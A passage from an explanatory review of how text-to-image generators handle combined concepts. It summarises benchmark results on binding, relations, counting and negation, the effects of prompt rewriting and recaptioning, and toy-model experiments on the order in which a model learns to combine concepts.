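They then trained both models further, with a separate reward for each atom. The generator made 16 pictures for each practice prompt. A vision-language model scored every atom and located the part of the picture that showed it, and the training made the successful choices in that part more likely. FLUX.2-dev rose to 85.9%, with counts up from 66% to 71% and positions from 73% to 77%. Qwen-Image-2512 rose to 80.8%, but its position score only went from 59.6% to 60.5%. The same vision-language model graded the pictures in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may come from adapting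 to that model's scoring biases. This is probably not the only cause, because scores on a separate test of overall quality also rose slightly.

### GenOlympiad

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) set out to find prompts that the best generators still get wrong. Claude Opus 5, a language model, drafted about 1,600 tasks from the researchers' examples. The researchers then tried the tasks on five generators and removed those that were too easy. The remaining 801 prompts average 199 words and cover nine areas of ability ("axes").

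Each task has easy questions, such as whether there are many dice in the picture, and hard ones, such as whether there are exactly 23 and whether they add up to 131. A picture that fails an easy question scores zero. For most of the hard questions, a vision-language model first marks the evidence on the picture, for example with a box around each die, and a small program then does the counting. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every question. The final verdicts matched human judges' verdicts on 95% of 365 sampled questions.

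Google's Nano Banana Pro has the highest strict score among the image generators, at 23.9. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro gets 15.1 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 gets 14.9. The original Nano Banana gets 5.5, although human judges gave it 96.7% on GenEval.

These scores are low by design, because the researchers kept only tasks on which their five trial generators did badly. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well generators handle ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues cite a strict score of 74.6% for GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, a benchmark of school and university subjects, whereas the same model scores 10.2 on GenOlympiad.

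The scores have risen with each OpenAI release, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0 for GPT-Image-1.5, 10.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 were among the five models in the trial, which may have lowered their scores and made the last increase look larger than it was. The rise from 5.2 to 14.9 is safer evidence of progress because neither GPT-Image-1 nor GPT-Image-2.5 was in the trial.

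Only some of the nine axes have much to do with combining concepts. Among the others, "latent computation" covers tasks like the dice, which require working out a set of numbers before drawing anything. "World-knowledge grounding" includes the current air quality in a given place, which skill at composition would not reveal. "Symbolic systems" includes chemical formulas and sheet music. An image generator can fail at all of these and still be good at combining familiar concepts.

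The axis closest to the avocado armchair is "counterfactual instruction following", which uses scenes that contradict expectations, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. "Spatial and 3D reasoning" also tests how the parts of a picture fit together, though it includes some demanding geometry, such as three-point perspective.

OpenAI's generators have improved much more on these two axes than on calculation or knowledge. From GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5, the counterfactual score rose from 7.0 to 23.0 and the spatial score from 1.3 to 18.4. Only text fidelity (writing inside the picture) gained more, rising from 11.4 to 30.4. Latent computation rose only from 2.9 to 6.5, and world knowledge from 3.9 to 6.8. GPT-Image-2.5's overall score of 14.9 therefore understates how well it handles unusual scenes, though even there it fails on more than three-quarters of the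 selected prompts.

### Rewriting a short prompt

In the GenEval audit, rewriting prompts most helped the models that were mediocre without it. Human judges scored FLUX.1-dev at 73.1% without rewriting and 95.3% with it, while Qwen-Image rose from 92.4% to 94.8%. Rewriting narrowed the range of scores among the four newest models from 20 points to at most 2.

In the language model's longer version of the bus and microwave prompt, a green bus with clean windows and empty seats is parked on the left, and a purple microwave sits on a flat surface on the right, with no overlap between them. The language model has chosen a layout and described each object and its colour in separate sentences, so some of the binding is done before the image generator starts. The judges compared the pictures with the original short prompt, so the extra details earned no credit in themselves.

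When GPT-4o rewrote the GenEval 2 prompts, FLUX.1-dev's human prompt-level score nearly doubled, from 15.3% to 29.5%. Qwen-Image's score rose from 26.8% to 35.8%, while Gemini's hardly changed, from 31.0% to 32.3%. Gemini may already do something similar internally, or it may just handle short prompts better. The audit results are consistent with either explanation.

### Better captions

Rewriting works partly because of how developers now train their generators. In 2023, Betker, Goh and colleagues described a change they made for DALL·E 3 in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. Captions from the internet tend to leave out where objects are, how many there are and what colour they are, and some barely relate to the picture. One picture of a bathtub was captioned with the address of a plumbing shop. ConceptMix found the same gaps in a sample from LAION-5B, where 476 of the 882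 captions that mentioned an object also mentioned a colour, but only 20 mentioned a spatial relation.

Betker and colleagues therefore trained a captioner, a language model that writes text about an image from a compressed description of it. They adjusted one version to write short captions about the main subject and another to write long ones that include the background, colours, style and any visible text. Replacing the original captions with generated ones is called recaptioning.

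To measure the effect, they trained three identical image generators on the same pictures with different captions: only the originals, 95% short synthetic captions, or 95% long synthetic captions. They used CLIP to rate how well new pictures matched their prompts. With original captions as prompts, both models trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than the model trained only on originals. With long synthetic captions as prompts, both did much better. The second test favours these two models because the same captioner wrote the prompts and their synthetic training captions. The first test doesn't have this problem.

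The three models were trained on the same pictures, so any improvement had to come from a clearer link between words and parts of an image. But CLIP's ratings are a crude measure of whether the details are right, and the researchers didn't test held-out combinations. DALL·E 3, which was trained on 95% synthetic captions, also had many other improvements over DALL·E 2, and the researchers warn against attributing its whole lead to the captions.

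A model trained on long captions does best with long prompts, so DALL·E 3 needed a language model to expand what users typed. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, expansion by GPT-4 raised DALL·E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%. The same expansion raised DALL·E 2's score by only about 3 points and SDXL's by about 4. Part of the benefit therefore comes from putting prompts into the style of text the generator was trained on, and a generator with different training might have needed less rewriting.

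The captioner was unreliable at describing where objects were in a picture, and Betker and colleagues blame this for DALL·E 3's trouble with phrases like "to the left of" and "underneath".

### When the language model solves the problem

On GenOlympiad, the language model can do much more than expand a description. The strict score for GPT-Image-2.5 more than doubled, from 14.9 to 33.0, when Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models, rewrite the prompts.

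Two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, also made the pictures without an image generator. Each wrote a web page whose code drew the scene, and a browser displayed it. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5, well above Nano Banana Pro, the best of the image generators.

| Strict score on GenOlympiad | GPT-Image-2.5 alone | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing by code | GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code |
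|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual instructions | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| All nine axes | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

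Rewriting raises the score for latent computation by far the most, from 6.5 to 55.8. GPT-5.6 Sol can work out which numbers the 23 dice should show and put them in the prompt, so GPT-Image-2.5 only has to draw them. Users get better images, but the gain comes from the language model's arithmetic rather than from the image generator.

Rewriting a GenOlympiad prompt helps little if the rewriter can't solve the problem in it. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1. The benchmark's prompts are already long and detailed, so there may be little to gain from adding description.

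Even the stronger rewriter didn't help with spatial tasks. The strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, while the relaxed score, which gives partial credit, stayed level. The drop may be due to chance, because when the researchers ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time without rewriting, its scores on single axes moved by up to 7 points, though its overall score was nearly the same.

GPT-5.6 Sol itself scored 28.2 on the same spatial tasks when it drew with code. It could evidently work out many of the layouts, so the difficulty seems to lie in turning them into a picture through a written prompt. Code can give each object's exact coordinates, whereas a prompt has to describe the arrangement in words that the image generator must then turn back into positions.

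Drawing by code also makes some kinds of combination trivial. A program that draws a star has separate settings for shape and colour, so making the star blue can't affect its shape, and a held-out combination like the blue star isn't a problem. The difficulty is instead in drawing things that are hard to describe in code, such as fur, faces or the upholstery of an avocado armchair. On a ten-point scale for visual quality, GPT-6 Astra's pictures got 4.61 and GPT-Image-2.5's got 5.51. GPT-6 Astra is also a general model and had internet access in this test, so its result of 40.5 isn't evidence about narrow systems.

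### How much credit goes to the image generator

For closed products, it is hard to separate the language model's contribution from the image generator's, even when nobody rewrites the prompt. According to *A New Top Banana* (2026), a Duke University blog post, GPT Image 2 uses a reasoning model from the GPT-5 series to plan where objects go before it draws them. OpenAI has described a thinking mode for the product but hasn't published enough to confirm these details. If the post is right, some of the recent progress on counterfactual and spatial prompts may be due to better planning by a language model. But GPT Image 2 scored only 5.6 on latent computation in GenOlympiad, which suggests that it did little such reasoning in the setting tested.

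Open generators offer better evidence, because researchers control what goes into them. On GenEval 2, with human judges and no prompt rewriting, the prompt-level score rose from 2.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, to 26.8% for Qwen-Image in 2025. On prompts with four atoms, it rose from 8% to 46%. Rewriting added another 9 points to Qwen-Image's overall score, much less than the 24 points it had already gained over the older model. Most of the improvement is therefore in the generator itself, if its text encoder and training captions count as part of it. Language models may have contributed to both, but they do so before the generator starts to draw, and no other system decides where objects go while it is drawing.

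Some evidence also suggests that generators can draw more combinations than they manage on the first attempt. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) used FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a fairly small open model, for both drawing and editing. A vision-language model turned each GenEval 2 prompt into a fixed list of requirements and reworded the prompt in several ways. Detectors and other tools then checked each picture against the list. If a picture failed a requirement, the system either edited it, for example by adding a missing cup, or drew a new one.

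The automatic prompt-level score rose from 34.2% to 71.5%, with an average of 13.6 drawings or edits per prompt. Making 32 pictures and keeping the one that a separate model rated highest raised the score to only 41.6%, so the gain didn't come only from more attempts.

FLUX.2-Klein-9B produced all of those pictures, so it can produce many combinations that it gets wrong at first. But the checking system found the mistakes and chose the corrections, and adding one cup to an existing picture is easier than drawing the whole scene. The 71.5% is a fair measure of the combined system, but the image generator still scores only 34.2% when it works from the prompt alone.

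## Which combinations fail, and why?

Current generators usually draw every object named in a short prompt. Most of their mistakes are in how they combine the objects. They may put a colour on the wrong object, swap the roles of two participants, draw the wrong number of things, or include something the user asked them to leave out. Some of these errors have become much rarer since 2022, while others have hardly changed.

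### Attributes on the wrong object

OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that DALL·E 2 could not reliably draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube", as Fu and colleagues recount. When it failed, it typically drew both cubes but swapped or mixed their colours. Marcus and Davis (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, described the general pattern, in which a feature named in the prompt usually appeared somewhere in the picture but not necessarily on the right object.

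One cause is the text encoder. Stable Diffusion and other early generators encoded their prompts with CLIP. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) explain that CLIP is likely to mislabel a picture of a red cube and a blue cylinder as "red cylinder" or "blue cube". It treats a caption as a "bag of words", capturing which words occur but little about which belong together. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a prompt and for the version with the colours swapped, the image network can barely tell them apart.

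Pearson and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion itself, by turning it into a classifier that picks whichever label helps it remove noise from a picture most accurately. They trained it further on computer-rendered shapes, holding out some pairs of colour and shape. With one object in the picture, it chose the right label 99.5% of the time for held-out pairs. With two objects, its accuracy on held-out pairs fell to 72.8%, even though it now had only three labels to choose from. Its accuracy on pairs from its training data was only 83.2%, so adding a second object reduced accuracy more than an unfamiliar pairing did. This was a test of recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about drawing.

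Colours can also leak from one object to another through cross-attention, when a region that is becoming the blue cube attends to the word "red". *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), lists methods that limit this, such as "bounded attention", which stops distinct objects from merging. These methods often work only for a few objects.

### Relations and reversed roles

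Objects also have to fill the right roles. In "a cat is chasing a mouse", an example from *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), the cat is the chaser and the mouse is the one being chased. The relation is asymmetric because swapping the animals changes the scene, whereas "a cat near a mouse" means the same in either order.

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) measured how well DALL·E 2 depicted relations. They chose eight physical relations, such as "in", "on" and "tied to", and seven that involve an agent, such as "pushing", "kicking" and "helping". For each relation they picked five random pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents, which gave 75 short prompts such as "a box on a knife". DALL·E 2 made 18 images per prompt. Each of 169 people looked at the images for ten prompts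 and selected those that matched.

On average, people accepted 22% of the images. They accepted 28% for relations with an agent and 17% for physical ones. Only touching, helping and kicking scored significantly above 25%, and no relation scored above 50%. Results also varied widely within a relation. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana".

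Conwell and Ullman argue that a system that had learned a relation would apply it to any pair of objects, so DALL·E 2 was probably relying on familiar scenes. They also note that DALL·E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. That comparison is harder to interpret, because it changes the preposition as well as the order, and a cup balanced on a spoon is an unusual request.

Fu and colleagues gave the 75 prompts to DALL·E 3, with prompt rewriting switched off. They had to reword 25 of the prompts, mostly because OpenAI's content rules blocked words such as "kicking" and "knife". DALL·E 3 made ten images per prompt, and 30 students judged them. Agreement rose for every relation tested, including from below 40% to above 80% for "on", "in" and "near".

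In the next experiment, Fu and colleagues took 30 prompts covering six relations, mostly ones that DALL·E 3 had handled best, and swapped the participants, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly overall, with large drops for "on", "in" and "chasing". It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where the swap preserves the meaning, so wording alone does not explain the drops. It also changed little for "helping", although that relation is asymmetric. People may judge such pictures generously, as Conwell and Ullman suggest that viewers can read help into almost any contact between two figures.

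In the pictures that people rejected most firmly, the participants were usually present, but the relation was wrong or the roles were swapped.

Fu and colleagues also checked whether improbable scenes failed more often. They used the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence, and found a correlation of only 0.09 with people's agreement. They take this as a sign that the reversed prompts failed because such scenes were rare in training. This evidence is very weak, because the correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation and the calculation treats the ten images for each prompt as independent. A sentence's likelihood also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so it is a poor measure of how often a scene appears in training images.

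The last experiment used 60 prompts with three participants and two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". A few pairs of relations did fairly well, including "helping" with "near", but most got low agreement.

OpenAI has since replaced both generators, and nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a 2026 model. Newer models handle relations better, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got most of the verbs in GenEval 2 right. But that benchmark did not compare scenes with versions in which the roles were swapped, so newer models could still be biased towards the familiar roles.

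### Why the familiar scene wins

A reversed scene might fail because it is rare in the training data, or because its familiar counterpart is so common. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to separate the two explanations with a benchmark called RoleBench. It covers ten actions, including chasing, riding, feeding and carrying, each with a common and a rare assignment of roles. An automatic grader scores how well each picture matches the requested prompt and how well it matches the reversed one. The bias is the difference:

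$$\beta = \text{score(reversed prompt)} - \text{score(requested prompt)}$$

A positive bias means the picture fits the reversed prompt better. On the rare prompts, all five generators had a positive bias, ranging from 10.1 points for AuraFlow2 to 23.1 for SDXL, with DALL·E 3 at 16.0. When the prompt was "mouse chasing cat", they often drew a cat chasing a mouse.

Yet these models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, also a rare scene. Malakouti and Kovashka infer that rarity alone doesn't cause the failure. In their account, pictures of cats chasing mice are common enough to bias the models towards that familiar scene, while pictures of boys chasing mice are not. This explanation fits the evidence well, but they did not count the scenes in any training set.

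Such prompts also fail in ways other than role reversal. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) sorted SDXL's failures on "a mouse chasing a cat" by type. Twelve images lacked one of the animals, and only two had the roles reversed. DALL·E 3 correctly drew a dog chasing a cat in 21 of 30 images. It did far worse on a cat chasing a dog, drawing the animals either not interacting or in each other's roles.

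Malakouti and Kovashka tested their explanation by training SDXL further on in-between scenes. For "mouse chasing cat", a language model proposed scenes that kept one participant in its unusual role, such as "mouse chasing boy" and "girl chasing cat". DALL·E 3 generated the pictures, and the researchers discarded those with the roles reversed. The training pictures never included a mouse chasing a cat, but SDXL's bias across the benchmark fell from 23.1 to 7.9. Training instead on DALL·E 3's pictures of the common and rare scenes reduced it only to about 15, probably because many pictures meant to show the rare scene showed the common one.

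This suggests that a generator can learn each role separately and carry it over to a new pair. But the training weakened the familiar, reversed scene, whose score fell from 79.7 to 65.8, much more than it strengthened the requested one, whose score rose from 56.6 to 57.9. In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's pictures to SDXL's by 69% to 22%, though they saw only its three best-scoring images.

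*Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* traces failures on relations to incomplete or unbalanced coverage in the training data, and reports that changing the balance improved generalisation without more images. Balancing a single pair may not be enough. *Evaluating Semantic Variation* reports that after SDXL was trained on equal numbers of images of mice chasing cats and cats chasing mice, reversals for an unseen pair, a man and a bull, stayed at two in one direction and rose from two to six in the other.

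### Counts

A prompt for seven flamingos may produce a realistic image of six or nine. According to Vatsa and colleagues, the error rate grows faster than the number requested, n. It is roughly proportional to n^β, with β between 1.2 and 1.5, so doubling n would multiply the error rate by 2.3 to 2.8. This can only hold over a limited range, since an error rate can't exceed 100%.

The survey gives two causes for counting errors. Fewer than 2% of training samples show more than five of the same object, so the model has few examples to learn from. Attention also processes all parts of the picture in parallel, with no step that keeps count. Methods that give the generator a box for each object make counts more precise, which gives the second explanation some support. If a model can draw seven flamingos when given seven boxes, its difficulty is in laying out seven places rather than in drawing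 the birds.

Even without a tally, a larger generator can produce the right number of objects more often when that number is small. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of Infinity, an open generator that predicts a picture's tokens one scale at a time, from coarse to fine. On GenEval's counting prompts, which ask for two to four objects, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 60% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 78%.

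### Negation

The prompt "a desk without a lamp" often produces a desk with a lamp. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary prompts with negated ones in 211,200 images from eleven open model configurations. To pass, a picture of "a non-red cup" had to contain a cup. On prompts about a single colour, accuracy was 85.0% when the colour was requested and 31.3% when it was excluded.

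That is worse than if the models had ignored the colour word. The benchmark uses ten colours, so a generator that drew the cup and picked its colour evenly at random would avoid red 90% of the time. Mentioning red seems to make the models more likely to draw it. Across all prompts, the image showed exactly what the prompt had excluded in 41.5% of failed statements.

The penalty was much smaller for relations, and almost zero for "near" and "far from". This is partly because the models were already weak on relations and had less accuracy to lose. The software also counts a negated relation as correct when it can't identify which relation the picture shows.

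A larger study, *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), compared each negated prompt with a positive version of the same prompt. Its automatic labels agree poorly with people's, so its human check is better evidence. That check covered 300 pairs of prompts on each of two recent open models, FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image-2512. The negation usually had too little effect, and the unwanted item or property was still visible in 87% of the negated images. The models reversed both prompts in only 3 of the 600 cases, leaving something out when asked for it and drawing it when told not to.

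The wording of the prompt also matters. In the automatic scores, the open models responded most to words with a visual meaning of their own, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", less to prefixes, as in "unlit", and least to "no" and "not". On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 was about 3.5 times as sensitive to negation as the open models, but still far from reliable. Some of that advantage may come from a language model that rewrites "a desk without a lamp" as something like "a bare desk".

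The most likely cause is that captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that explicit negations appear in about 0.4% of captions in COCO, 0.6% in LAION-400M and 2.5% in CC12M, another large collection. The LAION-400M share amounts to about 2.4 million captions, but they are spread across many kinds of objects and phrases. During training, the word "lamp" therefore almost always appears with a picture of a lamp. A direct test would be to train a generator on many more negated captions and see whether the failure goes away.

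### Better text encoders are not enough

CLIP's weaknesses explain much of why older generators fail. It loses track of which colour belongs to which object, and it encodes "left" and "right" very similarly. Pearson and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why CLIP struggled to tell a cube left of a sphere from a cube right of it, even after further training. The classifier built from Stable Diffusion couldn't tell the two apart either.

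Replacing the encoder doesn't reliably solve the problem, however. PixArt-α encodes prompts with T5-XXL, a large language model, but Shahabadi and colleagues found that it scored only 9% on GenEval's prompts with two coloured objects, compared with 21% for SDXL, which uses a version of CLIP. PixArt-α's smaller image network, with 0.6 billion parameters against SDXL's 3.5 billion, may have lowered its score.

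Negation gives a similar result. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to recognise negation, and overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions also ran with different guidance weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, but it gives no sign of a large benefit. An encoder that distinguishes "not red" from "red" helps only if the image network has learned to produce different images for the two.

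*FormalImG* (You, Shao and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) tested image generators on 4,000 instructions that correspond to formulas in first-order logic, a notation for statements with words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some". To draw "every cup is red or stands next to a plate", for example, a generator has to apply a condition to each cup, not just add objects to a list. Mainstream generators did well mainly on simple instructions and clearly worse as the parts of an instruction depended more on one another. Language models already handled this logical structure well in text, so You, Shao and colleagues also place the bottleneck in the step from language to image.

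This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that having a strong language model rewrite spatial prompts improved results very little. The generator still has to turn the words into positions.

### Several requirements at once

Vatsa and colleagues argue that the worst failures come when a prompt combines several kinds of requirement, as in "exactly three red apples to the left of a vase with no flowers". They measure the interference by comparing joint success with the product of the separate success rates:

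$$\rho=\frac{F_{\text{joint}}}{F_{\text{count}}\times F_{\text{spatial}}\times F_{\text{negation}}}$$

If the requirements succeed or fail independently, ρ is 1. Suppose a model meets each of three requirements 70% of the time. If they were independent, it would meet all three 0.7³, or 34%, of the time. If it meets all three only 20% of the time, ρ is 0.58. The survey uses these numbers as an illustration and does not measure ρ for any model.

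We can estimate the same ratio for binding from the GenEval scores that Shahabadi and colleagues report. A picture of a green bus and a purple microwave must show both objects in the correct colours, so the expected score below is the score for two objects multiplied by the square of the score for a single coloured object.

| Generator | Expected if independent (%) | Measured (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
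| PixArt-α (2023) | 32 | 9 | 0.29 |
| SDXL (2023) | 49 | 21 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1-schnell (2024) | 55 | 51 | 0.92 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 46 | 47 | 1.02 |
| Infinity-2B (2024) | 55 | 59 | 1.07 |
| Infinity-8B (2025) | 74 | 77 | 1.04 |

In the two models from 2023, combining the colours caused many more errors than the separate error rates would predict. In the newer models, this excess has almost disappeared. The estimate is rough because the prompts in the three categories differ and the grading software makes mistakes.

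In a second check, using NegT2IBench, the ratio for prompts with two positive statements is 0.56 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and between 0.84 and 1.02 for the nine newer models. For prompts with one positive and one negated statement, the newer models range from 0.65 to about 1, so negation still interferes with other requirements in some of them. These scores average over categories of unequal difficulty, which slightly inflates the ratios.

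On the longest prompts in GenEval 2, success still fell well below what independent errors would predict. In *Imag-Eval*, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) varied the number of objects and the number of rules independently across 1,140 prompts. Their results suggest that difficulty depends mainly on how many rules the picture has to satisfy and on tying each rule to the right object, so the number of words is probably not the main factor.

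### Can scaling close the gap?

Vatsa and colleagues conclude that simple scaling cannot fix these failures, because attention works with continuous quantities and is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. They cite the 2024 Stable Diffusion 3 paper and the 2023 DALL·E 3 paper for the claim that larger models suffer the same collapse on joint tasks.

The 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Infinity use the same text encoder, so comparing them is a newer test of the effect of size. On GenEval, the larger version scored 77% for two coloured objects, up from 59%, and 58% for positions, up from 27%. The gains were much smaller on some parts of a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, where the score for complex prompts rose from 0.382 to 0.397 and the score for depth relations from 0.406 to 0.414. The two versions may also differ in their training, so size may not explain all of the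 gains.

Model size seems to matter less for negation. On NegT2IBench, the 3-billion-parameter BLIP3-o NEXT scored 31.4% overall, while FLUX.2-klein-9B, which is three times as large, scored 26.6%. The survey's pessimistic conclusion is therefore better supported for negation than for binding, where newer models have already closed most of the gap.

The argument from attention is even weaker, because language models also rely on continuous attention, and You and colleagues found that these models handle logical structure in text well. The survey adds that satisfying many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it can't explain why a model fails to put three apples beside a vase.

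Further training can also improve existing designs. In *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained both diffusion models and token predictors on synthetic prompts of graded difficulty. Both kinds of model got better at combining concepts, and the method scaled better when the prompts went from easy to hard than when they came in random order. At least part of the deficit in those models therefore came from their original training.

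## In what order does a model learn to combine concepts?

To study how a generator learns to combine concepts, researchers save copies of a small model as it trains and prompt each copy for combinations missing from its training data. The model usually learns the training combinations first, then unseen ones that differ from them in one respect, and then those that differ in two. But this order has exceptions, and the model never learns to draw some unseen combinations correctly.

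### The cube of shapes

Most later work builds on an experiment by Okawa and colleagues. Each of their pictures is 28 by 28 pixels and shows one object, which is a circle or a triangle, large or small, and red or blue. This gives eight classes of picture, each with a three-digit code for shape, size and colour, such as 011 for a small blue circle.

The eight classes form the corners of a cube, which the researchers call a concept graph. An edge joins two classes if they differ in exactly one value. The concept distance between two classes is the smallest number of edges between them. For an unseen class, the relevant distance is to the nearest class in the training data.

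| Distance from the training data | Classes |
|---|---|
| 0 (in training) | Large red circle (000), large red triangle (100), small red circle (010), large blue circle (001) |
| 1 | Small red triangle (110), large blue triangle (101), small blue circle (011) |
| 2 | Small blue triangle (111) |

Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures from the first four classes, using the codes instead of captions. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the model generated 50 pictures of every class. Three simple classifiers then identified each picture's shape, size and colour, and a picture counted as correct only if all three matched the request. The classifiers made no mistakes on test pictures from the original dataset.

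The model learned the training classes first, then the classes at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle. By the fourth epoch it had the shapes and sizes roughly right, but it drew almost everything in red until about the tenth. It began to use blue correctly for classes at distance 1 around epoch 20, and for the small blue triangle around epoch 40. When the researchers added a fourth property, a black or white background, the model again learned the classes in order of distance, up to distance 3.

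However, this design can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of rarity. Blue, small and triangular are the rare values, each appearing in only one of the four training classes. Classes at distance 1 combine two rare values, and the class at distance 2 combines all three. Rarity doesn't explain why colour came last, though, since the three rare values appear in equally many training classes.

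### Why the last combination seems to appear suddenly

Okawa and colleagues call their explanation multiplicative emergence. To generate a small blue triangle, a model must get the shape, size and colour right at once, so its success depends on the product of the separate abilities.

They illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose a combination requires n abilities, and at every training step the model has a probability p of learning each one it still lacks. The probability that it still lacks a particular ability after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the probability that it has it is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the abilities are independent and the model never loses one, the probability that it has all of them is

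$$P=\bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n$$

With p = 0.05, this gives:

| Training steps | One ability | Three abilities | Six abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Someone who tests only the six-part combination sees almost no success for the first ten steps, although by then the model is 40% likely to have any given part. Harder combinations then follow fairly quickly. The probability of success passes one half after 14 steps for one ability, 31 for three, 44 for six and 57 for twelve, so each doubling from three onwards adds only 13 steps. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large models seem to gain abilities suddenly.

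But under this formula, the combination starts later without rising faster. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 43 steps for one ability and 57 for a combination of six. The toy model also assumes that a network with all the individual abilities can combine them without further learning. It therefore addresses when a combination succeeds, but not why a network can combine concepts at all.

In the actual experiment, the jump came mostly from colour, which the model learned late. Suppose the model is asked for a small blue triangle and draws a small red one. Its scores for size, colour and shape average 0.67, but their product is 0. Once the model gets the colour right, both the average and the product are 1. The jump is three times as large under the stricter measure, the product, but the improvement in colour is real under either measure.

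Researchers have had the same dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues that apparent leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth curves when answers earn partial credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, accepts this for some cases but points to sharp transitions in continuous measures as well. For pictures, the all-or-nothing score is what matters to users, who won't accept a red triangle when they asked for a blue one. Researchers also need the separate scores to find out whether anything changed abruptly inside the model.

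The model's design also affects how abruptly accuracy rises. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) extended Okawa's experiment to diffusion models that work on compressed images. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose gradually when the compressed image consisted of continuous numbers, and more abruptly when the compressor had learned to round its output to a fixed set of codes. The two versions were about equally accurate by the end of training.

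### When two concepts always appear together

Okawa and colleagues also found a training set that made the model fail. It contained large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. When they asked for small red or blue circles, the model drew small triangles.

Every value appears somewhere in this training set, so the test meets the usual conditions for compositional generalisation. But the data confounds two concepts, meaning that they occur together so consistently that the examples don't determine which one a label refers to. Every small object is a triangle, so the digit for "small" could equally mean "small triangle".

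Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) didn't repair the fault. The researchers first added large blue triangles, but this was unlikely to help because triangles were still the only small objects. When they added small circles directly, the new class overwrote much of what the model had learned before, including how to draw a large blue triangle.

Confounding doesn't always cause failure, though. In the first experiment, the only small objects were circles, yet the model learned to draw small triangles. Okawa and colleagues also tried two mirrored versions of each training set, with some of the values swapped. Whether the original set had worked or failed, one mirrored version worked and the other failed. In both of these failures, the model drew triangles when it should have drawn small circles. The outcome therefore depends on which concepts go together, and concept distance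 doesn't capture that.

It also depends on the weights with which training begins. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, repeated the failing experiment with different initial weights, which they drew at random from the range

$$-\frac{1}{d^{\gamma}}\;\;\text{to}\;\;\frac{1}{d^{\gamma}}$$

Here d is the number of inputs to a layer, and γ is 0.5 by default. For a layer with 100 inputs, the default allows weights of up to 0.1, while γ = 1 would allow only 0.01. As the researchers made the initial weights smaller, the model's output gradually changed from small triangles to the circles they had requested, with no change to the four training classes. They argue that small initial weights favour simpler solutions, in which the network learns a rule for each property instead of memorising whole combinations.

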